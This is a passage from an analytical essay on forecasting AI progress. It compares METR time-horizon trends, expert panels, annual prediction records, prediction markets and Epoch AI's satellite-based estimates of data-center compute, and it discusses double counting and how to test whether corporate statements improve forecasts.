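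*METR Time Horizons* may then have made the opposite error. In early 2026 it noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of compute spending, so developers could no longer expand it much faster than their total compute. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is still almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though the forecast has another year to come true.

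Better algorithms are one reason that growth in compute is only loosely linked to AI progress. Suppose a developer triples its training compute in a year while better methods halve the compute needed for any given result. The developer can then get results that would have taken six times its original compute with the old methods, but someone counting chips would see only a threefold increase. This gap may be widening, since METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research.

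Developers also divide their compute between research and customers. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centers to experiment on, train and deploy models, so a photograph of a building can't show how much of its compute goes to training. Company accounts sometimes include this information. Based on the figures in Anthropic's prospectus, up to about a quarter of its compute expense in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That information changes a forecast of training compute, and none of the other inputs supplies it.

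### Expert panels and annual predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks the same people for probabilities and quantities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and 58 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Its questions cover periods from a few months to 15 years ahead. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round on AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and large data center construction. These are much the same subjects executives discuss on earnings calls.

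One of the panel's long-range questions has already resolved. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, little more than a year after the survey.

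A 60% forecast isn't bad for something that happens, but the timing was a surprise. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 7% by November 2026. Enthusiasts did no better on the same subject. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025, but none did.

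Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel was right to discount the leaders' most sweeping claims for 2025 and 2026, which have mostly failed, but it was too cautious about mathematics. A forecaster comparing the panel's median with an executive's date should therefore consider the kind of ability involved instead of always trusting one side. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty, and the median alone doesn't show either.

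An older tournament has more resolved questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. These questions cover about three years, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over five to eight years.

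The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a longer public record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The ten predictions from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses.

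For predictions made up to 2024, the score with half credit was 75% on industry matters such as products and adoption, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. The samples are small, with only four predictions about investment. Many of the missed predictions came true later than expected. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

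The editors grade themselves, though they publish a reason for every verdict and never change the original wording. They also don't attach probabilities to their predictions, which is a more serious limitation. How good a 48% success rate is depends on how likely the events were, so it can't be compared directly with the record of company leaders, who chose different questions.

### Prediction markets

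A prediction market's prices work as probabilities. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs 30 cents implies about a 30% chance. Other sites, such as Metaculus, ask people for probabilities directly and combine the answers. The lead time is the time left until the question closes.

Markets suit company events, which have clear dates and outcomes. *FutureEval spring results*, about a 2026 Metaculus tournament, gives two examples: whether OpenAI would file a public-offering registration by March 15, and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1. The second resolved as yes. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the tournament's 297 questions and beat the best AI forecasting bots.

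That result shows who forecast better across many subjects, including elections and the weather, but not how accurate anyone was about AI. The markets on what executives would say have a clearer record, but it is much easier to predict whether an executive will say a certain word on a call next week than whether a model will be released next year. Neither result is good evidence of how well markets predict AI capabilities.

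Prediction markets also need precise questions. A trader can bet on whether OpenAI will file a form by a given date far more easily than on whether its next model will be useful to scientists. When a company defines the milestone itself, as OpenAI did with "research intern", the market price partly reflects what traders expect the company to announce.

### Chips, permits and satellite images

Data centers are hard to hide, and their owners need permits to build them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use both facts to estimate compute. They find sites through announcements, news and satellite images, then look for cleared land, finished roofs, backup generators and cooling equipment. Air-quality permits usually list the generators, and the generators often indicate how much power the site is designed to use.

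The cooling equipment is especially useful, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat:

computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = computer power / (power per chip × server overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the server overhead allows for processors, memory and networking. Epoch uses a factor of 1.74 for the server overhead when it lacks better data. With that factor, a site with 100 megawatts for its computers and chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,000 chips. At Epoch's standard cost of $38 billion a gigawatt, the site would cost around $3.8 billion.

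Epoch counted seven cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. In other checks, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. That range makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data. They think an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for the invented site means between 41,000 and 80,000 chips.

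Larger mistakes are possible. Epoch's researchers mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so their first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, because they have no cooling fans visible from above.

Construction gives more warning than most corporate statements. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Chip shipments give much less warning, because Epoch assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. Corporate guidance issued in January covers spending over the next 12 months but doesn't show where the machines will be or when they will run.

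These dates can slip, and the accuracy figures above are for the size of a site, not the date it opens. Outsiders cannot easily check the leading commercial alternative, a model from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm also uses satellite images, but it sells the model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

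Increased coverage can also be mistaken for growth in compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. Epoch estimates that it covered 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Adding up the sites in the database on each date would have shown about three times as much compute on the later date, even if the world had built nothing in between.

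### Double counting

Company guidance, expert panels, prediction markets and satellite estimates share sources, so a forecaster may be too confident when they all point to a building boom. Panelists and traders follow earnings calls, and 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave worked in industry. Analysts' capex forecasts often stay close to company guidance, and researchers who estimate chip sales rely heavily on chipmakers' reported revenue.

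Satellite research can depend on an executive's word. When Epoch estimated that xAI's Colossus 2 data center had 110,000 Nvidia chips in operation, it cited the appearance of the power turbines and "earlier tweets from Elon Musk". The estimate is therefore not fully independent confirmation of Musk's claims.

The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose a forecaster averages n forecasts that have the same typical error, and r is the correlation between their errors:

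error of the average = individual error × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If four forecasts are each off by 16% and their errors are unrelated, their average is off by 8%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by almost 15%, so the other three forecasts add very little. A forecaster who assumes the errors are independent will also be far too confident, because forecasts that share a mistake agree closely.

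Dates can help show whether one source drew on another. LEAP's second wave closed on September 15, 2025, so its answers can't reflect the earnings calls of that October, while a survey a month later could have repeated them. A forecaster can also ask which parts of an estimate depend on what the company said. METR's test results don't, and neither do photographs of a construction site. Epoch's images show that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, which independently supports reports that the company was slowing construction.

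Some overlap between sources is unavoidable and does no harm if the forecaster allows for it. A market price that already reflects an earnings call may be the best single forecast available, but a forecaster who then adjusts it upward because the call was optimistic counts the call twice.

### Testing whether corporate statements help

Two studies described earlier come closest to a direct test. Matera's study suggests that call transcripts add some information to financial data, and the study by Kim and colleagues suggests that market prices may already reflect most of what a transcript contains. But the outcomes were earnings and words, not AI capabilities, compute or safety commitments, so neither study tests the main question.

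A suitable test would start with questions about those three outcomes, written before anyone knows the answers. One group of forecasters would see METR's trend, the latest panel medians, market prices and satellite estimates. A second group would see the same material and a new corporate document, such as an earnings call or prospectus. A third would see the same material and an old document from the same company, to check that any improvement came from new information rather than extra reading. If the second group had clearly lower Brier scores than the other two, the new document helped.

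The market prices would have to be from just before the document's release, because the first group would learn some of its contents from later prices. Comparing prices from just before and just after the release would show how much traders learned from the document.

Language models could serve as the forecasters, since researchers can assign fresh copies to each group at little cost. They would need new questions to avoid lookahead bias. *AI forecasting in 2026* doubts claims that models match the best human forecasters because of the same bias. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet and adds new ones every night from prediction markets and public databases. Researchers could add corporate documents to a similar system.

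The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. Suppose corporate documents lower the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and the difference between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Researchers would then need about 780 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, more than twice as many as the whole spring Metaculus tournament had. They would need even more if several questions covered the same company, because those questions tend to have correlated outcomes. Researchers could collect enough questions about spending within a year or two, since hundreds of listed companies report capex every quarter, but collecting enough about major model releases would take much longer.
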